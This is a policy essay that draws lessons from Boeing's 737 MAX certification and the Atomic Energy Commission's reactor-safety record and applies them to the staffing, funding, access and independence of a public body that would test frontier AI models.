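Boeing built the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus. It put larger engines on a design the FAA first certified in 1967, and the engines made the plane less stable in some situations. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If a sensor showed the nose at too steep an angle to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one.

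In October 2018 a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 set off MCAS more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea. In March 2019 the same kind of fault brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The two crashes killed 346 passengers and crew.

The House committee traced what people at Boeing had known about MCAS and a related cockpit alert, and how much of it they told the FAA:

| When | What people at Boeing knew | What they told the FAA |
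|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Calling MCAS a new function might mean more certification work and pilot training | With a representative's approval, Boeing described it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system |
| 2015–2018 | In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, and found the result "catastrophic" | Nothing, although several representatives knew |
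| March 2016 | Boeing was redesigning MCAS to move the stabilizer further | FAA test pilots knew, but Boeing did not notify the office overseeing certification |
| June 2016 | A test pilot had trouble controlling the plane when MCAS activated repeatedly, and a representative questioned this | Nothing. Boeing found no breach of a requirement and made small changes |
| 2017 | An alert that should have warned of disagreement between the sensors did not work on most MAX planes | Nothing, and Boeing went on delivering the planes |

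Boeing disputes the first item. Its lawyer told the committee that the staff had agreed to keep using the name MCAS, but the committee pointed out that, according to the same record, the name was for internal use only.

The representatives broke no specific rule when they kept quiet about the simulator test. They had to judge whether the design complied with the regulations, and they were not required to report a worrying result that breached no regulation. The broken alert was different because it was part of the design the FAA had certified.

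The most damaging information gap concerned the redesign of MCAS. While Boeing was making MCAS more powerful, it asked the FAA group responsible for pilot training for permission to remove MCAS from the flight manual. The group agreed without knowing about the redesign, and learned of it only after the first crash. Boeing was responsible for telling the certification office, but the FAA's test pilots also failed to tell their colleagues.

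A review by the FAA, NASA and regulators from nine other jurisdictions found that the FAA had at first kept the review of safety documents related to MCAS and then delegated it. It concluded that the FAA had been unable to independently assess whether Boeing's work on MCAS was adequate. The House committee argued that FAA specialists who knew the details would probably have seen that MCAS could overpower the pilots' other controls. That is plausible, but the committee made this judgment after the crashes, and the FAA test pilots who knew about the redesign did not stop it.

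The committee also found that senior FAA managers had overruled the agency's own specialists in Boeing's favor, including on the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. Even if the FAA had delegated nothing, its engineers would still have answered to those managers.

### The defense of delegation

The FAA has delegated certification work for more than 50 years, and aviation authorities in other countries also delegate it. The manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best, and the agency has never had enough people to replace them. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018.

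Flying also became much safer under this system. Two months before the Lion Air crash, the FAA reported that deaths per 100 million passengers had fallen by 95 percent in 20 years. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines had one passenger death while operating roughly 10 million flights a year. This record is evidence against the claim that delegation is inherently reckless.

The record is weaker evidence for Boeing's version of delegation than it seems. It covers only deaths on American airlines, so it leaves out both MAX crashes, although the FAA had certified the plane. Better training, maintenance and air traffic control also contributed to the improvement in safety. Much of that improvement came before 2009, when the FAA finished introducing the system that let companies appoint their own representatives.

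There had been warnings about that system. In 2015 the inspector general found that the FAA's oversight often turned up paperwork errors instead of serious safety problems. In February 2017, a month before the agency certified the MAX, unions representing its engineers and inspectors wrote that it "contradicts human nature" to assume a company under financial pressure will always judge itself correctly. The unions stood to gain from more government jobs, but they were right about the risk.

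Delegation remains defensible for routine work, but a regulator must know which tasks are routine, and the FAA depended on Boeing for that knowledge. Once Boeing had described MCAS as a small addition to an existing system, reviewing it looked like work the agency could safely delegate.

### The 2020 law and delegation in 2026

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which addressed several of these failures directly:

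- A manufacturer must tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without a command from the pilots, including how it might fail.
- Except for routine tasks, the FAA must check the assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates a finding that depends on them.
- The FAA must approve each new employee whom a company chooses to act for it.
- Supervisors at airliner manufacturers can face fines for interfering with those employees' work.

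The first rule would have covered MCAS, and the second would have made the FAA examine how quickly Boeing expected pilots to respond. But manufacturers still pay and supervise the people who act for the agency.

Congress also showed how hard it is to hold a large manufacturer to a deadline. Boeing had earlier persuaded the FAA that installing a modern crew alerting system on the MAX would cost too much for the safety it would add. The 2020 law required such systems on airliners certified after a two-year grace period. When two more versions of the MAX were about to miss that deadline, Congress exempted them in return for other safety improvements.

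Boeing has since regained most of what it lost. In 2022 the FAA renewed Boeing's general authority to act on the agency's behalf, but for three years instead of the usual five because it wanted to see improvements first, according to a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025). The agency renewed that authority for another three years in May 2025.

The FAA had separately stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. These certificates confirm that each finished plane is safe to operate. The FAA (2025) let Boeing resume issuing them for some of these planes from September 29, 2025, in alternating weeks with the agency. The FAA (2026) let Boeing issue all the certificates for both models from July 20, 2026, after finding over eight months that production quality was comparable whether Boeing or the agency issued them.

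Having company and government inspectors alternate weeks is a sensible way to test whether an inspector's employer matters, and an AI regulator could copy it by having company and government teams take turns on similar evaluations. But Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the results, so its good behavior is limited evidence of what will happen when the FAA watches less closely. The agency's announcement also gives no figures.

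The planes were still not safe after the FAA took back the final check from Boeing. In January 2024, when the FAA was issuing the certificate for every new 737 MAX, a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX 9 in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had not put back the bolts that held it. An inspector at the end of the production line could not see behind the panel, so the mistake had to be caught earlier, on the factory floor.

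### A public body that promoted reactors

Nuclear power had the opposite arrangement. In 1954 Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) the job of both promoting and regulating the new industry. The AEC also made nuclear weapons, which took up much of its money and attention. Contractors ran its laboratories, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and a reactor testing station in Idaho. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992) tells this history from the agency's records. Walker was the official historian of the AEC's successor, but he says it placed no restrictions on him, and his account is often unflattering.

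The AEC's most serious safety dispute was about emergency cooling. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to flood the core before the fuel melts. By the late 1960s companies were building much larger reactors, and a melted core might break through the containment building. Safety therefore depended heavily on the emergency system, but nobody had tested one in a real reactor accident.

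The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) planned a test in Idaho in which researchers would run a small reactor, break a pipe on purpose and see whether the emergency water cooled the core. In 1967 they expected to finish by September 1972, but by early 1970 the AEC did not expect the main tests to start until late 1974. The contractor managed the project poorly, and the AEC changed the test's purpose and demanded higher building standards.

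Money was also short. The AEC's annual spending on safety research for ordinary reactors fell from more than $30 million in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971. Meanwhile, it increased research on the breeder reactor, which would produce more fuel than it used and which the AEC's leaders and its overseers in Congress considered a national priority. Walker does not think tight budgets were necessarily the main cause of the Idaho delays, but they did stop or suspend other tests and put researchers out of work.

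The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) officials who licensed reactors needed the results of safety research but did not control it. A separate division that developed new reactors set the research priorities and divided the money. The licensing staff could complain, but the commissioners supported the breeder reactor. The industry did not provide the research either. Manufacturers insisted that their designs were already safe and that the AEC should pay to answer its own questions.

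### The dispute over core cooling

In November and December 1970, the Idaho researchers ran four small preliminary tests. They heated a model core electrically, let the water escape through a break, and then injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure kept the coolant out of the core, and about 90 percent of it flowed out through the same break.

The tests did not prove that a real system would fail. The model had a 9-inch core, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, and one cooling loop, where commercial plants had two to four, so water had fewer ways to reach the core. Still, the result contradicted the researchers' predictions, and similar prediction methods supported the safety case for commercial plants.

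The AEC had a strong reason to keep the matter quiet, because its overseers in Congress were complaining about slow licensing and opponents of several plants were already raising doubts about emergency cooling. Harold Price, the head of regulation, set a task force to work but wanted to avoid public discussion until it reported. The agency had also limited publicity a few years earlier, when it published another task force's report on emergency cooling with a press release that revealed nothing about the findings.

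In June 1971 the AEC issued interim rules for emergency cooling systems. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group of critics based in Massachusetts, challenged them, and the AEC held hearings from January 1972 to July 1973. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* (Ford, 2019), an account by one of the group's leaders, describes the critics' astonishment at how many people at the government's laboratories in Oak Ridge and Idaho disagreed with the AEC's official position. Philip Rittenhouse of Oak Ridge testified about his doubts and named colleagues who shared them.

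Dissent could damage a career. Alvin Weinberg, who had directed Oak Ridge since 1955 and had pressed for more attention to reactor safety, lost his post in 1973. He later wrote that Chet Holifield, a powerful member of the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC, had told him that if he was worried about safety, it might be time for him to leave nuclear energy. In September 1974 Carl Hocevar, a safety analyst in Idaho, resigned in protest, and his letter criticizing the AEC made the front page of the New York Times. These are the dissenters' own accounts, and Weinberg had other disagreements with the AEC, but both men had spent their careers in nuclear power.

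The hearings led the AEC in December 1973 to lower the maximum temperature that fuel could reach in an accident from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit and to tighten the methods for calculating it. The large test in Idaho finally ran with a nuclear core in December 1978, and the emergency water cooled the fuel better than the official calculations had predicted. The AEC had been broadly right that the systems would work but, as its critics had argued, it had made that claim without the evidence to support it.

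### The split of 1974

The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC. Its promotional work and laboratories went to a new energy agency, later part of the Department of Energy, and its regulatory work went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975. Congress also gave the NRC a research office, which could choose and fund the studies the regulator needed, so a reactor developer no longer set the regulator's research priorities.

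The NRC hired many of the national laboratories that had worked for the AEC, including the Idaho site, rather than getting its own. A regulator can therefore choose its own research questions without owning all the equipment, but its contractors may also depend on money from an agency that promotes the technology.

The separation did not guarantee that the regulator would ask the right questions. The cooling dispute had focused on the sudden break of a large pipe. But the worst accident at an American power reactor, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, began with a minor malfunction and a valve that stuck open. The emergency cooling started, but operators misunderstood their instruments and turned it down, and about half the core melted. As with MCAS, the experts had paid too little attention to how people would respond to confusing signals.

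### What carries over to AI

The redesign of MCAS has a close parallel in AI, where a developer can continue to train a model or change its safeguards after an outside body has tested it. OpenAI said that the GPT-6.2 Astra it released had tighter safeguards than the version AISI tested, but outsiders could not confirm this without testing the released version. Any public testing system needs to require developers to report significant changes and give testers the right to repeat their tests.

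Reporting duties should also cover worrying results that break no rule, such as the test pilot's 10 seconds. This matters even more in AI, which has few rules. The staff who see such results need a direct way to reach the regulator. The international review of the MAX recommended that Boeing's representatives be able to speak to FAA engineers without fear of punishment. OpenAI's limits on Apollo's conversations with employees have the same weakness as Boeing's layer of managers.

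Fear of liability cannot replace these measures. The MAX crashes led to a grounding of about 20 months in the United States and cost Boeing more than $20 billion. In terms of the earlier calculation, Boeing paid for a large share of the harm, and the prospect of paying should have made it careful. Boeing still misjudged the probability of an accident, and the FAA relied on its estimate.

#### The maturity of the science

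Aviation's division of labor depends on rules that took decades to develop, whereas many AI risks still have no accepted test. If a government let a company judge whether its own model would deceive its operators, the company would also be choosing how to test for deception. The FAA's principle is to keep new and critical work for itself. A regulator that followed this principle would have to do most evaluations of frontier models itself and delegate more only as the methods became routine.

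AI safety today is more like reactor safety in 1970, when experts relied on predictions that few experiments had checked. That strengthens the case for public research, since neither the reactor manufacturers nor the AEC's development division was in a hurry to run the experiments. It also makes openness about disagreement more valuable, because a regulator cannot look up the right answer.

#### The pace of change

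Boeing launched the MAX in 2011 and the FAA certified it in 2017. The Idaho reactor test took longer. AI developers release new models so often that a public laboratory working at either speed would be studying models that few people still used. The laboratory could partly avoid this problem by working on methods that apply to many models, such as AISI's cyber ranges.

Companies also release AI models too quickly for the lengthy review of every detail that the FAA's critics wanted for the MAX. A regulator would have to concentrate on the largest changes between models, so it would need companies to describe those changes honestly. But an AI model is easier to copy and retest than an airliner, so a public body with good access could repeat a company's test in days.

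People have so far learned less from accidents in AI than in aviation. A plane crash is obvious, and investigators can recover the flight recorders. An AI system may do harm that nobody connects with it, and the company usually holds the records. Aviation's low death rate comes from decades of learning from visible failures, and AI regulators cannot assume they will learn the same way without compulsory reporting and access to company records.

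#### The number of firms

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine systems for auditing risky industries, mostly in the United States. Governments were more directly involved where potential harm and uncertainty were high, where checks were expensive or involved sensitive information, and where a few companies dominated the market. Frontier AI has these features. The paper recommends that public bodies take part directly in critical model evaluations, especially those that need white-box access, while private auditors could handle many checks of security and company procedures.

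The paper by Stein and colleagues describes who does the auditing but does not measure whether it works. For example, it classes aviation as an industry in which public bodies are heavily involved at every stage, from designing an audit to judging the evidence. That is formally true, but Boeing's employees were doing most of the certification tasks on the MAX. A law that puts a public body in charge of AI evaluations could likewise leave most of the judgments to the developers.

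When an industry has only a few companies, officials can get to know each one well, but each is also hard to punish. The FAA had an office devoted to Boeing, and the unions complained that it concentrated on what Boeing needed to get its planes certified. An AI regulator could rotate its staff between developers so that they are less likely to focus on one company's needs and can compare the companies' methods.

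Foreign regulators provide another check. China grounded the MAX two days before the United States did in March 2019, and European and Canadian authorities did their own reviews before letting it fly again. AISI and the EU's AI Office could do something similar for AI, but a foreign regulator can examine an airliner that an airline wants to fly in its country, whereas the US government can deny AISI any access to an unreleased model.

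#### Governments with an interest in AI

The AEC shows that a public body can have a conflict of interest. Its licensing staff did not profit from reactors, but they worked for an agency whose leaders wanted nuclear power to succeed. The US center has a milder form of the same problem because it has a Commerce Department mission to promote American AI. Samuel Hammond's 2023 plan would have come closer to recreating the AEC, because the same government project would have both built powerful models and overseen the companies.

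The 1974 remedy is a reasonable guide for AI. One agency can develop or promote the technology if another decides what is safe and has its own money for research. The safety agency could use the other agency's computers, or a company's, as the NRC used laboratories it did not own. But it would need to choose its own experiments and be free to publish the results, including those that embarrass the computers' owner.

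## What a transfer would require

A government that takes over safety testing has to hire people who can do it, give them computers, and get them the legal right to see the models. Stein and colleagues made the most systematic estimate of how many people it would need. They also compared nine auditing systems to work out which tasks a public body should take on.

### Which checks a public body would do

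Stein and colleagues propose three steps for deciding who should carry out a particular check:

1. Judge how critical it is. That depends on how much harm could fall on outsiders, how uncertain the risk is, how costly it is to verify the company's claims, and how sensitive the information is. If these are high, a public body or an expert it appoints should do the work.
2. Ask who already has the staff, skills and access, or could build them. Efficiency matters more when a check is less critical, and private firms cope better with large numbers of checks.
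3. Choose the kind of auditor whose strengths fit those two answers.

A public body would test whether a model with its safeguards off can help someone design a virus, because a mistake could kill people who never used the model, no standard test exists, and terrorists would want to see the results. Private auditors can check whether a company followed its own procedure for reporting incidents, which mostly involves reading documents and interviewing staff, as they already do in many industries. They can also run standard black-box tests. Government can limit itself to supervising the auditors.

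The method leaves room for different conclusions about frontier AI. The researchers scored each industry from 1 to 3 on several factors, using rough proxies such as the number of news results about its risks. Cybersecurity at nuclear plants averaged 2.66, aviation 2.43 and the rating of securities 1.5, while frontier AI's score ranged from 1.7 to 2.86. Someone who doubts that AI could cause a catastrophe can therefore follow all three steps and still leave nearly everything to private auditors.

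Stein and colleagues did not measure whether any of the nine systems works, so their staffing figures show how many people governments employ, but not whether that is too few or too many. A large staff does not guarantee effective oversight, since the FAA employed many people when it missed the redesign of MCAS.

### Estimates from an industry's revenue

The paper concludes that a public body in a jurisdiction as large as the United States would need hundreds of staff if AI remains risky and a few companies dominate it. The researchers calculated this by dividing the number of officials who audit each industry by that industry's yearly revenue, then multiplying by $25 billion, the size of the American generative AI industry in 2024.

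That revenue figure is badly out of date. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion. Axios reported in September, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. Together they make about $135 billion, although this total is worldwide and covers only two companies. The last column of the table uses it in the same calculation.

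| Industry | Officials who audit it | Officials per $1 billion of revenue | Scaled to $25 billion | Scaled to $135 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity at nuclear plants | about 40 | 66.7 | 1,250–2,000 | 9,000 |
| Aviation | about 1,800 | 28.9 | 600–900 | 3,900 |
| Cybersecurity of the power grid | under 30 | 13.6 | 250–400 | 1,830 |
| Medical devices | about 1,200 | 6.5 | 100–200 | 880 |
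| Rating of securities | 30 | 0.2 | under 30 | 26 |

American aviation has 1,822 officials and revenue of $63 billion, or 28.9 officials per billion dollars. At that ratio, a $25 billion industry would need 723 officials, which the researchers widen to a range of 600–900. With revenue of $135 billion, a handful of AI developers would need about 3,900, more than twice as many as American aviation has.

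The result is absurd because revenue is a poor guide to how much testing is needed. An airline needs more planes to carry twice as many passengers, and inspectors must check each one. An AI developer can serve twice as many customers with more copies of the same model, which testers need to examine only once. Revenue can also understate the need for testing, since an open-weight model may earn its developer very little and still be dangerous. Stein and colleagues concede that the size of the industry does not necessarily match the demand for audits.

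The figures for the older industries have problems too. The nuclear figure divides 36 officials by the small market for cybersecurity products at nuclear plants rather than by the value of the electricity. In aviation, 1,370 of the 1,822 officials belong to a branch of the FAA that mostly oversees airlines, pilots and repair shops. By the paper's estimate, about 452 certify aircraft or oversee manufacturers, which is closer to testing new AI models. Repeating the calculation with 452 gives about 180 officials for a $25 billion industry. But the 452 excludes the roughly 1,500 Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA, and a public body that refused to delegate such work would have to replace people like them.

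### Counting the tests

It makes more sense to estimate staffing from the work. Suppose 6 frontier developers each release 4 models a year, and a public body tests every model for 5 kinds of danger. Each test takes 12 people 6 weeks, and one person works 46 weeks a year. Twelve is the most people that Stein and colleagues expect a single threat to need, and the other figures are illustrative.

- 6 developers × 4 releases × 5 risk areas = 120 tests a year
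- 120 tests × 12 people × 6 weeks = 8,640 weeks of work
- 8,640 ÷ 46 = about 188 full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE is one person's full working time for a year

The staffing estimate depends a good deal on the assumptions. The body would need 282 full-time equivalent (FTE) staff if each developer released a model every two months, and 132 if half the releases were small updates that needed only two of the five tests.

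Stein and colleagues also asked 11 specialists from companies, regulators, universities and nonprofits how much work a thorough audit of one model would require within a few years if the risks proved serious. For each of the four most demanding kinds of test, their answers ranged from 10 to 100 people working for a month. Adding the time to manage the tests and judge the results, and multiplying by 24 models, gives roughly 100 to 960 FTE. The true range is probably narrower, because the four tests are unlikely to all need the fewest people or all need the most, but 188 FTE is toward its low end.

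The average also understates the staff needed in busy periods. If 24 releases were spread evenly over the year, about three models would be under test at any time, but Anthropic and OpenAI alone launched five in September 2026. Testing six models at once would occupy 360 people. Stein and colleagues suggest keeping a pool of approved outside experts for such periods, though many of them would be busy with the same companies' private audits.

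The 188 people are all testers, but a laboratory also needs managers, security staff, lawyers and software developers. In the regulators that Stein and colleagues consider most comparable, around 70 to 90 percent of staff are technical. At 80 percent, a laboratory with 188 testers would have a total staff of 235. AISI had about 90 technical people among 250 staff in August 2025, and at that ratio the total would be about 520. These totals exclude safety research, so "hundreds" is a reasonable minimum for public testing alone.

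### Budgets and headcounts today

No existing body is large enough.

| Body | Money | All staff | Technical or safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | about £66 million ($89 million) a year | about 250 in 2025 | over 100 |
| US center | $10 million a year, or $15 million with a loan | less than a third of AISI's | no published figure |
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million to start with | about 145 | 35 to just over 40 |
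| Testing body in the count above | see below | 235–520 | 188 |

AISI's 100 or so technical staff could complete about 64 of the 120 tests if they all worked only on testing, but many of them study persuasion, alignment and other subjects.

The EU AI Office has the widest legal powers and, by the same calculation, enough staff for 23 tests. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 staff in the Office's evaluation unit, while the Commission's figure in Agence Europe was "over 40". Associated Press' *EU to Crack Down on AI Deepfakes, Illicit Imagery and Hacking* (2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies. Those 38 may be new posts or another count of much the same team.

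Several people have suggested how large that team should be. In December 2024, Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 people in the compliance and safety units. An expert quoted in Dagens PS's Swedish report *EU blir världens AI-polis* said the team needed more than 150. Eight think tanks asked for 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a short item on a Czech business site. These figures are close to 188, but all come from people who want stricter enforcement. With 36 staff, the Office can at least concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models, as Chloé Touzet of the advocacy group SaferAI advised in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

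#### Six times or eight times

Journalists disagree about how much more funding AISI has than its American counterpart because they count the American money differently. Transformer wrote that AISI had almost six times the American center's funding, whereas the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* put the center's funding at about one-eighth of AISI's. Congress gave the center $10 million this year, and a federal technology fund lent it another $10 million spread over two years. The AP counts only the money from Congress, while Transformer adds half the loan, for a total of $15 million.

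Mint's *AI oversight* puts AISI's budget at about £66 million. That is about $89 million at the exchange rate used in October by Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which converted £120 million to $161 million. AISI's budget is therefore 5.9 times $15 million and 8.9 times $10 million. The AP's "one-eighth" fits an AISI budget closer to £60 million, so the AP probably used an older or rounder figure.

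The gap between AISI's budget and the center's is about to grow. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised AISI an additional £120 million but did not say over how many years. If spread over three, the money would bring AISI's budget to about £106 million a year, or 14 times the center's regular budget. techUK, the British technology industry's trade association, had asked for the money. Its *Budget Bytes* (2026) confirmed the sum after the Budget and called it a "welcome win" for that reason, so at least some of the industry would rather have a competent public tester than a weak one.

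Dividing AISI's budget by its 2025 headcount gives about £264,000 a person, including computing and grants. At that rate, a staff of 235 would cost £62 million a year and a staff of 520 about £137 million ($184 million). The larger sum is less than 0.2 percent of the reported revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. A rich government could afford it, or a levy on developers could pay for it.

### Pay and recruitment

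Hiring staff is harder than securing funding. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that the Office was advertising lightly taxed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000. Technical staff at the leading companies could easily earn seven-figure packages, and a few earned hundreds of millions. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, said the Office's salaries would be good in almost any other sector.

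Paying 188 testers $120,000 each would cost about $23 million a year. Paying them $1 million each would cost $188 million, more than twice AISI's budget. A levy on the industry could easily cover the difference, but few politicians would want to defend paying a government tester several times as much as the head of government.

A public laboratory doesn't have to match the companies' pay fully. AISI pays more than usual civil service rates but far less than OpenAI, and it still attracted senior people. Some researchers accept lower pay for access to several companies' models, or for a job with no product to defend. That works for a hundred people, but it is uncertain whether it would work for several hundred in several countries at once. Public bodies already compete with one another for staff, and at least two people left the AI Office for AISI in 2025.

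Nationality rules and slow procedures also lose candidates. The AI Office takes only EU citizens and faces pressure to balance 27 nationalities, while AISI can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. Some applicants to the Office took other work while waiting months for an answer. In 2025 it had more than 125 staff and planned to hire 35 more by the end of the year, but by the following summer it had about 145. Applications to be its lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reported the appointment of Alessandro Abate of Oxford about 19 months later, by which time several generations of models had been released and replaced.

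### Computing power

Testing a model takes far less computing than training one, but it can still be expensive. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's Zero Energy range cost $168. If each of the 120 yearly tests needed 1,000 runs at that price, the total would be about $20 million, more than the US center's budget.

In a July briefing summarized in MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), AISI warned that cheap evaluations can underestimate what a model can do, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive." A model tested on a small budget can look safer than it is, because an attacker with a large budget may get results that the tester never saw.

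Research that requires training large models is much further out of reach. *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024) notes that Princeton announced the purchase of 300 advanced chips in the same week that Meta announced 350,000. Switzerland's national supercomputing center, one of the better-equipped public institutions, had more than 10,000. With cooling, 10,000 such chips draw roughly 15 megawatts. In September 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated the largest AI data center's power at about 946 megawatts.

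A government could rent computers, build its own, or make developers set aside part of theirs for public experiments. The third option is cheap but needs strict confidentiality rules, because each company could see what the public scientists were doing on its machines.

Accepting donated computing is riskier. The British government is putting £100 million into a new AI Biosecurity Lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic are adding up to £200 million in credits for their models. The lab will look for biological threats and won't evaluate its donors' products, so the conflict of interest is mild. A testing laboratory that got two thirds of its resources from the companies it tested would struggle to convince people that it was independent.

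### Staff who come from companies or leave for them

Public bodies recruit from the companies because the people with experience work there. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, is a technology investor. An early recruit to the AI Office's safety unit, Simon Möller, came from Google.

Testers hired from AI companies may go easy on former colleagues, or hold shares that rise when a model passes. They may also be harsher than anyone else, as some left because they thought their employer was careless. Testers leaving for jobs at those companies are probably the greater worry, because someone who earns $120,000 and hopes for a $1 million job has a reason not to offend the company that might offer it.

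American law restricts some conflicts of interest. Federal officials may not work on a matter that affects their own finances or those of a company with which they are negotiating a job. They generally stay out of specific matters involving a former employer for a year. After they leave government, they may never represent a company before it on a specific matter they handled, but they may work for that company. EU officials must report any new job for two years after leaving, and their institution can forbid one that conflicts with its interests.

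These rules suit an industry with many companies better than one with six. A tester who came from OpenAI can stay out of OpenAI's evaluations but would still help OpenAI by failing Anthropic's model. Still, keeping testers out of some evaluations would reduce the body's capacity only slightly. If a third of the 188 testers came from the six developers, and each sat out one developer's tests, the body would lose the work of about 10 people.

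The waiting periods and financial disclosure that Brundage and colleagues recommend for private auditors would also suit public testers, if the public body paid their salaries while they waited. If 15 percent of the 188 left each year, paying each of them $120,000 for a year's wait would cost about $3.4 million. But a tester with an offer of $1 million would still give up $880,000 by waiting, and people who foresee that may never join. A six-month wait that applied only to companies whose models the person had tested would deter fewer recruits and still make a quick exchange of favors harder.

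### Security, access and independence

#### Handling models safely

A public body that kept copies of six companies' model weights would be an unusually attractive target for thieves, because one break-in could yield all six companies' weights. The body could instead test each model on the developer's own machines, but the developer might then see the test questions and train its next model on them. Stein and colleagues want security clearances for people who test the internal workings of very capable models, and precautions to keep test material out of training data. Brundage and colleagues suggest that only some members of a team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under strict confidentiality.

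A sensible compromise is to leave the weights with the companies and let public staff control the room, the test software and the records. AISI's accident in July shows that the staff would also need to watch dangerous tests as they run.

#### A legal right of access

In older industries, regulators' access to information varies with the danger. According to Stein and colleagues, regulators of aviation, medical devices and nuclear cybersecurity can get information on demand, while those who oversee accounting and power-grid security can get it only when they suspect a problem. A tester of frontier AI would need access on demand, because a model may have a dangerous ability without showing any outward sign of it.

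The EU comes closest to this. The Commission can demand documents and access to a model, and it can interview a company's staff. The main weakness of the EU's approach is that it is unclear whether these powers cover models still in development. A country could remove that doubt by law for companies within its borders. For most of the leading Western developers, that would mean an American law.

#### Leadership, publication and money

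Collin Burns lost his appointment within days, which suggests that the director needs a fixed term and protection from dismissal. Governments can also weaken a body by leaving the director's job empty, as at the US center, so a law could set a deadline for each appointment and name a deputy who takes over automatically.

A right to publish would cost very little. It should let the public body report its results and name any model or record that a company refused to share.

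Funding has to last long enough to persuade people to leave secure jobs. In 2025 the British government gave AISI £240 million, more than three and a half times its present annual budget. The US center's funding is decided each year, and Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026) reported that the president wanted to cut NIST, its parent agency, in 2027. Congress often ignores such proposals. For 2026 it gave NIST $492 million more than the president had requested, including at least $55 million for AI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce, Justice and Science bill*. The center's $10 million is presumably part of that. Even so, a researcher deciding whether to move to Washington can't be sure that Congress will reject the 2027 cuts.

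### Work that would stay with the companies

Some safety work has to be done alongside training, because researchers need to trace a problem to its source and fix it in the next run. Routine monitoring is almost as hard to transfer. OpenAI's alert about the message board came on a Saturday in June, and its staff had to decide immediately whether to stop the evaluation.

Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about 4.7 people, counting weekends and holidays. A public team with four people always monitoring each of six developers would need about 114 staff. They would still depend on the companies' monitoring tools. It would be cheaper to require the companies to monitor their own systems, report alerts to the public body within hours and keep the records.

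Companies would also still decide what to build. A public body can discover that a model is dangerous, but the engineers who design its training decide whether to try a safer method. A transfer could do harm if those engineers came to think of safety as the government's job.

### Whether companies would do less

The worry has some basis in theory. The invented model from earlier has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion in harm, of which the company expects to pay a tenth. A $30 million precaution that halves the risk would save the company $50 million in expected payments, so the company would take it and the risk would fall to 0.5 percent.

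Now suppose a public laboratory starts testing, and its work alone also halves the risk. The company's precaution would then reduce the remaining risk from 0.5 percent to 0.25 percent and save the company only $25 million, so the company drops it. The risk stays at 0.5 percent, and taxpayers have paid for a laboratory without reducing it.

The outcome changes if failing a public test is expensive. Suppose dropping the precaution makes failure 10 percentage points more likely, and the delay after a failure costs the company $100 million. The precaution then saves the company another $10 million. The total saving is $35 million, which is more than the precaution costs, so the company keeps it and the risk falls to 0.25 percent.

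Experience in other industries fits both parts of this example. American reactor manufacturers left much of the safety research to the Atomic Energy Commission, but meat inspection is a closer parallel. Federal inspectors had examined carcasses in American slaughterhouses since 1906, and by the 1990s the Agriculture Department was concerned that some plants relied on the inspectors to find problems. In 1996 the department required plants to write and follow their own plans for controlling contamination, but it kept the inspectors.

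In other cases, public oversight has led companies to do more. Drug companies still pay for most of the trials of their own products because the Food and Drug Administration will not approve a drug without that evidence. Polluters in Gujarat made an effort because a regulator could act on honest audits. None of these cases shows how much safety work a company drops when a public body takes over testing, and chemical plants and slaughterhouses are very different from AI laboratories. Together, the cases suggest that companies do less when officials do the work for them, and more when officials demand proof and can punish companies that fail to provide it.

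A law could therefore leave the developer responsible for testing and have the public body repeat the most important tests. The developer would have to hand over its results first, so officials could see whether it had missed something. Passing the public tests should not protect the developer in court, because that protection would give it less reason to be careful.

If companies cut their safety teams after a transfer, it would be hard to tell whether the transfer was the cause. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team when no public body had taken over the work, so such cuts can happen without a transfer. Developers could report the staff and computing power they devote to safety to the public body each year, starting before any work moves, so that officials could compare the figures from before and after.
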